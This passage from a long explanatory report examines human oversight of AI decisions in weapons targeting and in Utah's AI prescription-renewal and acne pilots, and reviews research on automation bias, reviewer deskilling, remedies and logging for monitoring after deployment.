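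The panel's evidence supports a weaker claim. The panel documented that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and described what the weapon was programmed to do. It did not identify a particular attack in which the link was off and the software picked the target, or state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while running autonomously. The passage also groups the Kargu-2 with ordinary remotely piloted drones and describes the convoys as "remotely engaged", so a reader can't tell which weapon did what.

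The manufacturer, STM, had advertised an autonomous mode. After the panel's report came out, STM's chief executive said that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses the button. STM has an interest in saying so, but its denial is compatible with everything the panel published.

An autonomous attack may well have happened, but the published evidence shows only that one was possible. The weapon's logs, a record of the radio link or the orders its users received could settle whether it happened, but none of these is public.

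### Limits set before the system starts

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that last-moment human approval is least reliable where the stakes are highest. In his example, intelligence has linked a white van to a threat, and a van appears. The operator has little time and the same weak signals as the software. If the van's movements and timing are regular enough to guide a person, Santoro writes, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he doubts that a frightened, tired person will read them correctly.

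In his view, commanders and lawyers should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians, because individual soldiers under fire will each decide differently. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is drifting, such as an unusual pattern of attacks.

Santoro's argument is persuasive when the operator sees only what the software sees. But a soldier who has spent a week on the street may know that the van delivers bread, and engineers could add this to the model only if somebody had recorded it. Applying a trade-off consistently doesn't make it acceptable. The numbers of civilian deaths that Israeli officers said were allowed in Gaza were also set in advance. Detecting drift takes many attacks, so people may die before anyone sees the pattern.

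An advantage of advance limits is that people can work on them when they are not under fire. An army might allow a drone to search for armoured vehicles inside a square two kilometres wide, for ten minutes, after an observer has confirmed that no civilians are there. Software can easily enforce the limits on area and time. The limit on target type is harder to enforce, because the drone must be able to tell an armoured vehicle from a combine harvester.

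The observer's report also goes out of date. Ten minutes is a reasonable limit on its age for an empty field, but probably too long for a road refugees are using.

### Referring doubtful cases, and sampling the rest

Medicine makes more use of referral, in which software handles the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. In the example with 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, suppose the software refers the 100 cases it is least sure of, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. Reviewers who spend ten minutes on each case catch 80% of those 30 errors and still overturn 2% of the correct recommendations they see. About 27 errors remain after 17 hours of work, compared with 39 when reviewers looked at all 1,000 cases and caught 60% of the errors.

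The result depends on the software's errors being concentrated among the doubtful cases. If errors are no more common there than among the rest, the 100 referrals contain only five of them, and about 48 errors remain. Referral would have done little to protect the school in Minab, for example, because confidence in its classification stayed high throughout.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions after the fact can show whether the system is getting worse, though it can't help a patient who has already taken the drug. A small sample can easily miss errors. If 1% of 1,000 monthly decisions are wrong and a doctor reads 5% of the decisions, the chance of seeing even one error that month is about 39%. Reading 10% raises it to 63%. A clinic could do better by also checking the riskiest decisions, as long as it keeps these extra checks separate from the random sample when it estimates the error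 rate.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying to move in stages from having humans approve each AI decision to having them review a sample. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend certain rules for companies that want to test AI products. The first medical test to attract national attention came from Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, both sides signed it in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. A patient first proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The software compares this with a national pharmacy database, and if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a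 doctor takes over. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a treatment. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

The original list has 192 drugs, including blood pressure pills, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers and blood thinners. The agreement excludes controlled substances. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, adds pain management drugs, ADHD drugs and injectables to the exclusions. "Pain management" presumably means opioids and similar drugs, because ibuprofen and several other painkillers are on the list.

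A list of generic names is a rather coarse limit because it doesn't distinguish between forms of the same drug. Ketorolac, for instance, comes as eye drops and as tablets, and American labelling restricts use of the tablets to five days, so a 30-day renewal of the tablets would be wrong. The list doesn't rule out such a renewal, but the agreement also says that the number of renewals will follow the accepted standard of care for each drug, which should prevent it.

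Doctors review the software's decisions in three ways as the pilot grows:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, the software sends the renewal and a doctor reviews every one afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts disagree about what the 250 covers. Becker's Hospital Review, relaying Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement sets the total at 250 patients, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same figure. Because the drug list has nine classes, the Politico version would mean 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also describes the middle stage as a 10% sample, but the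 agreement requires a review of every case.

Even with a perfect record over 250 patients, the true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as 1.2%, by the rule for rare errors. The evidence is weaker for individual drugs. If 12 of the 250 take a blood thinner and all 12 renewals are right, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 22%. Reviewing 250 patients in each drug class would have removed much of this doubt.

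### What the doctors found

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic says that its AI and human clinicians agreed on treatment in 99.2% of cases. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, not renewals, in which the two agreed on the most likely diagnosis 81% of the time. According to AP, company scientists wrote the study and nobody outside the company had reviewed it. Urgent-care patients come in with a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on noticing a change in a patient who may have no complaint.

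The pilot has since produced figures for actual renewals. Over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of requests and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

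Per 1,000 requests, this means the software would renew 720 prescriptions by itself, and a doctor would have wanted to know more before renewing about 65 of them. Those 65 renewals would not necessarily be dangerous. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, rates the disagreements reported by then between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office wrote that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

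Fierce Healthcare also reports a more favorable result, that in 97% of recommended renewals, either the first doctor or a second one found the renewal appropriate. But the second doctor reviewed only cases where the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could only raise the score. Two doctors who each approved a random 91% of cases without reading them would reach 99% by this method. A fairer check would also send some of the approved renewals to a second doctor. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, which is a more useful comparison. The reviewers work for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent evaluation.

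Doctronic now has to decide whether to reduce the overcautious referrals. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would save doctors' time and let more patients renew quickly, but it would also change the referral threshold, so the agreement figures collected so far would no longer apply. The state office has said it isn't rushing to make the system less cautious.

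The unreviewed stage has not begun, according to all available accounts. In July, Doctronic told AP that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In August, seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that doctors were still reviewing every case before the prescription went out, and no later public report appears to show a change. The January headlines about an AI that prescribes without a doctor described something Doctronic is allowed to do but apparently has not yet done.

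### The licensing board's objection

Members of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. Eleven of the 14 signed a letter asking the state to suspend it. AP dates the letter to March, but the state's reply refers to one dated 20 April. The board argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a doctor has to check for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Its head, Alan Smith, gave AP the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds after six months that a patient's history has changed.

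The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every decision. Officials promised that the software would have to show consistent safety before it moved on. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory, and offered to share data on how often doctors and the AI agreed.

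This answers the worry about patients in the first stage, but the board also objected to the later stages. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure at each stage, such as how often the software agrees with doctors and how often human review is requested, but it doesn't set a passing score. Without one fixed beforehand, outsiders can't easily judge whether 91% agreement with doctors justifies moving to the next stage, or whether 85% would have been too low.

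The board's comparison also depends on how much doctors know when they renew a prescription. Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may learn more than a hurried doctor does. But a patient's own doctor usually has the medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether the pilot should require access to that record, and compares the pilot's information with what doctors ordinarily have when they renew a drug. The state's slides later listed improved requirements on health records and continuity of care among the changes to the pilot.

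Utah also shortened the drug list. Its slides mention one removed drug, but AP reports several, including one for irregular heartbeats. That drug is presumably flecainide, the only one the original list gives for arrhythmia. The state and the board now have a joint working group.

The list could also grow. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add some of the injectables it left out for safety, once the system has been shown to work. Under the agreement, the office's director can amend the proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, calls this kind of risk "scope creep", where the maker of a system that people have already accepted may be able to change it a good deal without the scrutiny it got at the start.

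### Whether federal law allows it

The main legal challenge to the pilot is an argument that Sara Gerke, Glenn Cohen and Ravi Parikh published in the New England Journal of Medicine; no court is hearing it. Gerke explains the argument in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*. Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. If the software is a medical device, it would typically need FDA review before use, even in a pilot. A federal rule also requires prescriptions, including refills, to come from a practitioner "licensed by law", which Gerke reads as a licensed human.

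Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. They would not tell AP whether they had asked the FDA for permission. In January the FDA declined to comment to Politico, saying the pilot was outside its purview, and it has taken no enforcement action. The pilot can continue as long as the FDA doesn't act, but a later administration could take a different view.

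Gerke's reading of the refill rule seems the more straightforward one, but it makes little difference while a licensed doctor authorises each renewal. It would matter from the 251st patient, when that requirement ends. The agreement then lets a clinician be the named prescriber without dealing with the patient, and Utah promises not to discipline them for it. It is doubtful that a name on the form would satisfy federal law.

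### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah let a second company's software go further and choose a drug for patients with no earlier prescription. Nolla Health's app examines photographs of the patient's face, scores the acne and picks one of eight creams and gels. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, patients must be adults with mild to moderate acne, and the app may not prescribe pills or treat anyone who is pregnant or has a weakened immune system. The company must report any adverse event within 24 hours.

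A doctor reviews every prescription before it goes out, but only for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the app sends the prescription and a doctor reviews it within the weekly check, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Doctors then check at least 10% a month. (KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* puts the middle group at about 500.)

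Even with no serious errors in a hundred patients, the true error rate could still be 3%. That would be alarming for blood thinners but is easier to accept for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The bigger danger may be that the app mistakes another skin disease for acne and the patient waits months before seeing anyone. Nolla's weekly check-ins should shorten that wait if patients answer them.

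Utah seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before getting permission, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. At about the same time, the state approved two further pilots, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight, so regulators can refuse each reduction instead of having it happen automatically after a set number of patients.

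## Why human reviewers miss machine errors, and what helps

Doctors in Utah agreed with 91% of the prescription renewals that Doctronic's software recommended. The rate could be high because the software is good or because the doctors got used to agreeing with it. Finding out which requires seeing what reviewers do when the software is wrong.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a radiologist accepts software's incorrect reading of a scan. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a nurse doesn't check on a patient whose sepsis did not trigger an alarm. These terms can also describe faults in a language model's advice, but here they refer to mistakes by the person using it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when following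 it would be better. The same reviewer can show both tendencies, accepting a bad recommendation and later overruling a good one.

### Why better machines can get less scrutiny

Suppose a reviewer checks 50 recommendations a day. If one in 10 is wrong, about five errors come up each day. If one in 1,000 is wrong, an error comes up about once every 20 working days, and every careful check in between confirms that the software was right.

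*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Rarity alone can make people more likely to miss something. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

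A more accurate system can be safer even when reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If the software's error rate falls from 10% to 1% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 20%, uncaught errors fall from 4% of cases to 0.8%. But reviewers catch only two errors per 1,000 cases instead of 60. A hospital that still assumes they catch 60% of errors will expect half as many errors to reach patients as do.

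People also defer more when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. Officers reportedly had 20 seconds for each name on Lavender's list, so they could check almost nothing.

Deferring to a machine is sometimes correct. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The navy tells them to keep their hands off the stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Reviewers therefore need to roughly match their trust in a system to its accuracy on each case, which is harder than being suspicious of everything.

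### The Patriot crews

In 2003, Patriot's computers wrongly classified a British Tornado and an American F-18 as missiles, and three airmen died. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software and run it largely automatically. Automatic operation would have suited the heavy missile attacks the army expected, but the board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

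The crew that shot down the Tornado had little to check the computer against. According to Brookings, their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through another battery. The electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft also failed. The Defense Science Board listed that system's poor performance first among the shortfalls behind the shootdowns, and noted that it had already done badly in training exercises.

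Accounts of the F-18 shootdown differ on whether anyone deliberately decided to fire. According to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report quoted by Brookings, the operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This would be a clear error of commission. But in Hawley's account, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status and the system then fired automatically, without anyone making a deliberate decision to fire. The Defense Science Board says there is often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

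Calling the crews biased may also blame the wrong people. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote those procedures are at fault. And the crews had some reason to trust Patriot against missiles, because the batteries engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage.

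The US Army later required crews to use manual mode against aircraft, according to Brookings. Crews may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and usually do. A rule that gives people control over one class of target depends on the machine classifying targets correctly. The computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the new rule might not have saved it.

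### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under stress, rejected the identification.

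The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes an endorsement by Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe wrote that Aegis had collected accurate data, but that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. People had to make that identification, so the inquiry does not support the claim that the crew rejected one made by the machine.

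The plane took off from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used, 27 minutes after any scheduled airline departure, while the Vincennes was fighting small Iranian boats. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code. A sailor saw a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. Crowe thought the code might have come from another aircraft. The sailor had pointed the query at the area around the airfield, and the equipment kept querying that area unless someone manually moved it to follow the plane. One officer suggested the plane might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre disputed the F-14 label.

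The crew then misread the plane's altitude. The reports to the captain were correct until the plane was about 15 nautical miles away. After that, a sailor reported that it was descending, as an attacker might, although the recorded data show it was climbing. Three others on watch believed the same, though perhaps not independently. Within 20 to 30 seconds of the first report of a descent, the captain decided to fire. He had known of the possible threat for less than five minutes.

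The crew therefore acted against accurate altitude data, which resembles algorithm aversion. Identifying the plane as an F-14 is closer to automation bias, because the crew trusted an equipment reading that may have come from another plane. Neither term fits well. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the information to match, which psychologists call *scenario fulfilment*.

Crowe doubted that knowing the correct altitude would have changed the captain's decision, because an unidentified plane was still approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. He may be right, but he was defending the captain, and his first public account had been wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had said the plane was diving outside its normal air corridor, but the inquiry found that it was climbing inside one.

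He did recommend looking at a simple change to the ship's large display so that it could show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. A crew member who could see the word "ascending" would have been less likely to report a descent. Tired people can misread accurate data when they have to work out the trend from changing numbers during a gunfight.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Experiments can isolate the effect of wrong advice better than accident reports can, because the researchers decide when the machine is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations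 from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Both groups' averages include three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three.

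Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors.

The trial was small and used written cases, and half the recommendations given to one group were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. All participants had taken the training, so the result shows only that training didn't prevent the problem, not whether it helped. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that it can be. It describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals well below what they managed unaided.

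*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
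|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI was fictitious and wrong unusually often in the second set, so these percentages don't predict readers' accuracy in a clinic.

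Advice can still do more good than harm overall. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, so the advice improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than 26% of the time (4.8 / (4.8 + 13.4) = 0.26). Students gained 13.0 points from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, which raises the threshold to about 42%. Almost any system worth buying would exceed both thresholds, so its advice would do more good than harm if a corrected reading helps a patient as much as a new error harms one. However, the patients harmed are not the same people as those helped, and a hospital that could prevent the new errors would still keep the corrections.

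These experiments mostly measure errors of commission, in which doctors follow wrong advice. Researchers know much less about what doctors overlook when software gives no alert. Such oversights could be the bigger danger with a sepsis alarm that misses most cases.

### West Point cadets and members of the public

Kahn and colleagues ran one of the few such experiments on people in military training. In May 2025, they showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether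 the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages understate the risk because they include trials where the advice was right. In an analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

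The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, while the public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. This seems sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the researchers had randomised which recommendations were right.

The study's figures on algorithm aversion are less convincing. Cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and the researchers conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias in both groups. But the advice was right in only about half of the trials, so this would mean that people rejected around nine in ten correct recommendations. According to the paper, the analysis covered advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but the number of trials doesn't fit.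 The 236 cadets did five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of the rounds, which gives about 519 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer because the advice agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues caution that some people may have kept their answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

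The comparison on wrong advice holds up better, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, and the two surveys were three years apart, a period when AI changed rapidly. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores corrects for part of this. Only 45% of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit, and no lives depended on their answers. It is unknown whether older, tired officers would do as well with hundreds of targets to review overnight.

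### Whether a person and a machine do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that a person working with an AI usually did better than the person alone, but on average did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person was already better than the AI, perhaps because such people could tell when to overrule it.

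*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American physicians worked through up to six difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians gained little from a model that outperformed them. They may have distrusted its answers, or not known how to ask, since the researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave the model when it worked alone.

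Later work suggests that how doctors use the model explains a good part of this. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 clinicians, but instructed a GPT-4 model to compare its diagnosis with the clinician's, list their disagreements and criticise both. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's view, and 85% when they saw the AI's view first. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from either group that used it.

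The clinicians clearly improved, but the trial gives no sign that a clinician and the AI together did better than the AI alone. In 8% of the cases where the clinician had answered first, answers on diagnosis and next steps got worse after discussion with the AI. In the NOHARM study, physicians with access to the newer GPT-5.4 also scored below leading models on their own.

These trials don't show that hospitals should remove the doctor. In them, as in NOHARM, another doctor had already examined the patient and chosen the facts. On a ward, a doctor's main contribution may be noticing that the file is wrong, which none of these trials measures. In targeting, that may be what matters most, as it would have been for the school in Minab.

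### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer also needs to be able to do the job without the machine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before its introduction and 22.4% during the three months after.

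If the fall reflects lost skill, about six in every 100 patients had a growth that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. But the study was observational. It compared different patients before and after, and other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop. Three months also seems a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill, so they may instead have become less attentive without on-screen prompts. Patients' growths would be missed either way, but inattention would be easier to reverse.

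The same worry applies to militaries, which could lose the software to jamming or a cyberattack. Staff who have only ever selected targets from a ranked list on Maven may struggle to build a list from separate sources, and they may be less likely to notice when something on the list looks odd. No published study appears to have measured this in targeting staff. An army could measure it by having them work without the software for a day every few months and comparing the results over time.

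### How well the remedies work

The evidence for the following remedies comes from medicine and laboratory tasks, and some of it is limited. No published study appears to have tested them on military staff choosing real targets.

The most common suggestion is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's answer, so that it can't shape what they look for. Everett and colleagues tested this order and found no overall advantage. On diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better. But the AI in that trial was usually right, so the clinicians who relied on it did well. A trial with planted errors could produce the opposite result. The West Point cadets and the X-ray readers had also answered first, and wrong advice harmed them much less than it harmed the mammogram readers. This is only a hint that answering first helps, because the tasks were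 so different.

Having the clinician judge first can go wrong if the software has access to the clinician's answer. In a sample of cases where the clinician answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should have the software produce its answer before anyone enters theirs.

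Confidence signals have the best direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that included three deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Those who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

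The real benefit could therefore be very small or quite large. The trial tested both signals together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light works only if the other models spot the error. If three models all read the same outdated database entry, the light would probably show green, and staff might then check the target even less.

Explaining AI advice to reviewers has produced mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did 12.2 points better than those with no AI, while a plain answer or a list of five possible diagnoses brought no clear improvement. Some of the benefit may have come from better advice, because the step-by-step answers were right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared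 with 15 for the plain answers and 13 for the top diagnosis on the lists. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation probably helps most when it names facts that the reader can check elsewhere.

Planting errors for reviewers to find might help by making errors less rare. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some engineering students to automation failures while they trained on a simulated life-support system. Those students later checked its advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. A simple warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the influence of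 a biased AI in experiments with fictitious tissue samples. Medicine and the military could both use planted errors cheaply, as long as someone removes each one before it reaches a patient or a pilot.

A second reader helps only to the extent that the two readers make different mistakes. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in 54.5% of cases where the software's suggestion was wrong. If two of them had made errors independently, both would have been wrong in about 30% of those cases. But if both see the same suggestion, it is likely to mislead them on the same images, and the figure could stay close to 54.5%. One reader should therefore work without seeing the software's answer. This requires a second salary, which clinics often buy the software to avoid.

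None of these experiments tested the effect of extra time alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered first took about a minute longer per case and did no better. The captain of the Vincennes could not have waited long, and the Patriot crew, without its communications equipment, might have learned little by waiting. Extra time is useful to a reviewer who has another source to consult, such as a recent photograph or a colleague who knows the area.

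Armies could test most of this in exercises they already run. Organisers could plant outdated classifications in a practice target list, have half the teams look at a recent image before they see the software's label, and count how many errors each half catches. If looking at the image first raised the share caught from 20% to 60%, about 25 planted errors in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference.

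## Finding errors after deployment and assigning responsibility

Reviewers will miss some of a system's errors, so whoever runs it needs a way to notice the harm afterwards, stop the system if necessary, and decide who is responsible. All of this depends on the records people keep at the time.

### What to record

For each decision, the log should contain:

- The inputs as the system received them, with their dates. If someone later corrects a database entry, investigators still need to see the old one.
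- The version of the software and the threshold in force.
- The advice, with any score or confidence level that the user saw.
- What the person did, how long they took, what else they looked at, and why they overruled the advice if they did.
- The outcome, who established it and how.

These details let investigators distinguish faults that look the same from outside but need different repairs. If a patient dies of untreated sepsis, the cause may be a blood test result that arrived late, a model that gave her a low risk score, or an alert that a nurse dismissed in two seconds.

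A language model's log needs to include the full question and the exact reply, because the model's answers vary and its developer can change the model at any time. An FDA discussion paper from August raises the possibility that makers of medical products will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own software, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

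### Outcomes that nobody observes

The outcome is the hardest item to fill in, partly because treatment can hide it, as intensive care hid the danger of asthma in the pneumonia records. Suppose an alarm flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 50 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 10 of the other 900, so the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV) is 50% and its sensitivity is 83%. Staff then treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 of the 50 from deteriorating. The records show only 20 flagged patients who got worse, so the PPV appears to be 20% and the sensitivity 67%. If treatment had prevented 45 of the 50 cases, the PPV would appear to be 5%.

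Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When treatment became 16 percentage points more common, an unchanged model appeared to lose about 40% of its sensitivity and 65% of its positive predictive value. A hospital that believed those figures might switch off an alarm that was saving lives.

Their correction adds the prevented cases back:

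true PPV = observed PPV + (share of all patients the alarm saved) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, that is 20% + 3%/10% = 50%. To get the 3%, the hospital must estimate how well the treatment works and how much more often staff give it because of the alarm. The estimate will be inaccurate if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons that aren't in the records. Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would give a more reliable estimate, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically doubtful once staff rely on the tool.

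Missing outcomes can also make a system look better than it is. British radiology departments find mistakes partly by comparing readings of the same image. If software reported normal chest X-rays by itself, there would be no human reading to compare, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out. They suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the software calls normal. (UK rules currently require a human to sign every report, so this is a proposal for later.)

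An army can miss errors both in strikes that nobody investigates and in decisions to spare a target. If an officer rejects a proposed target, the army may never learn whether it was valid, so it can't tell good rejections from bad ones.

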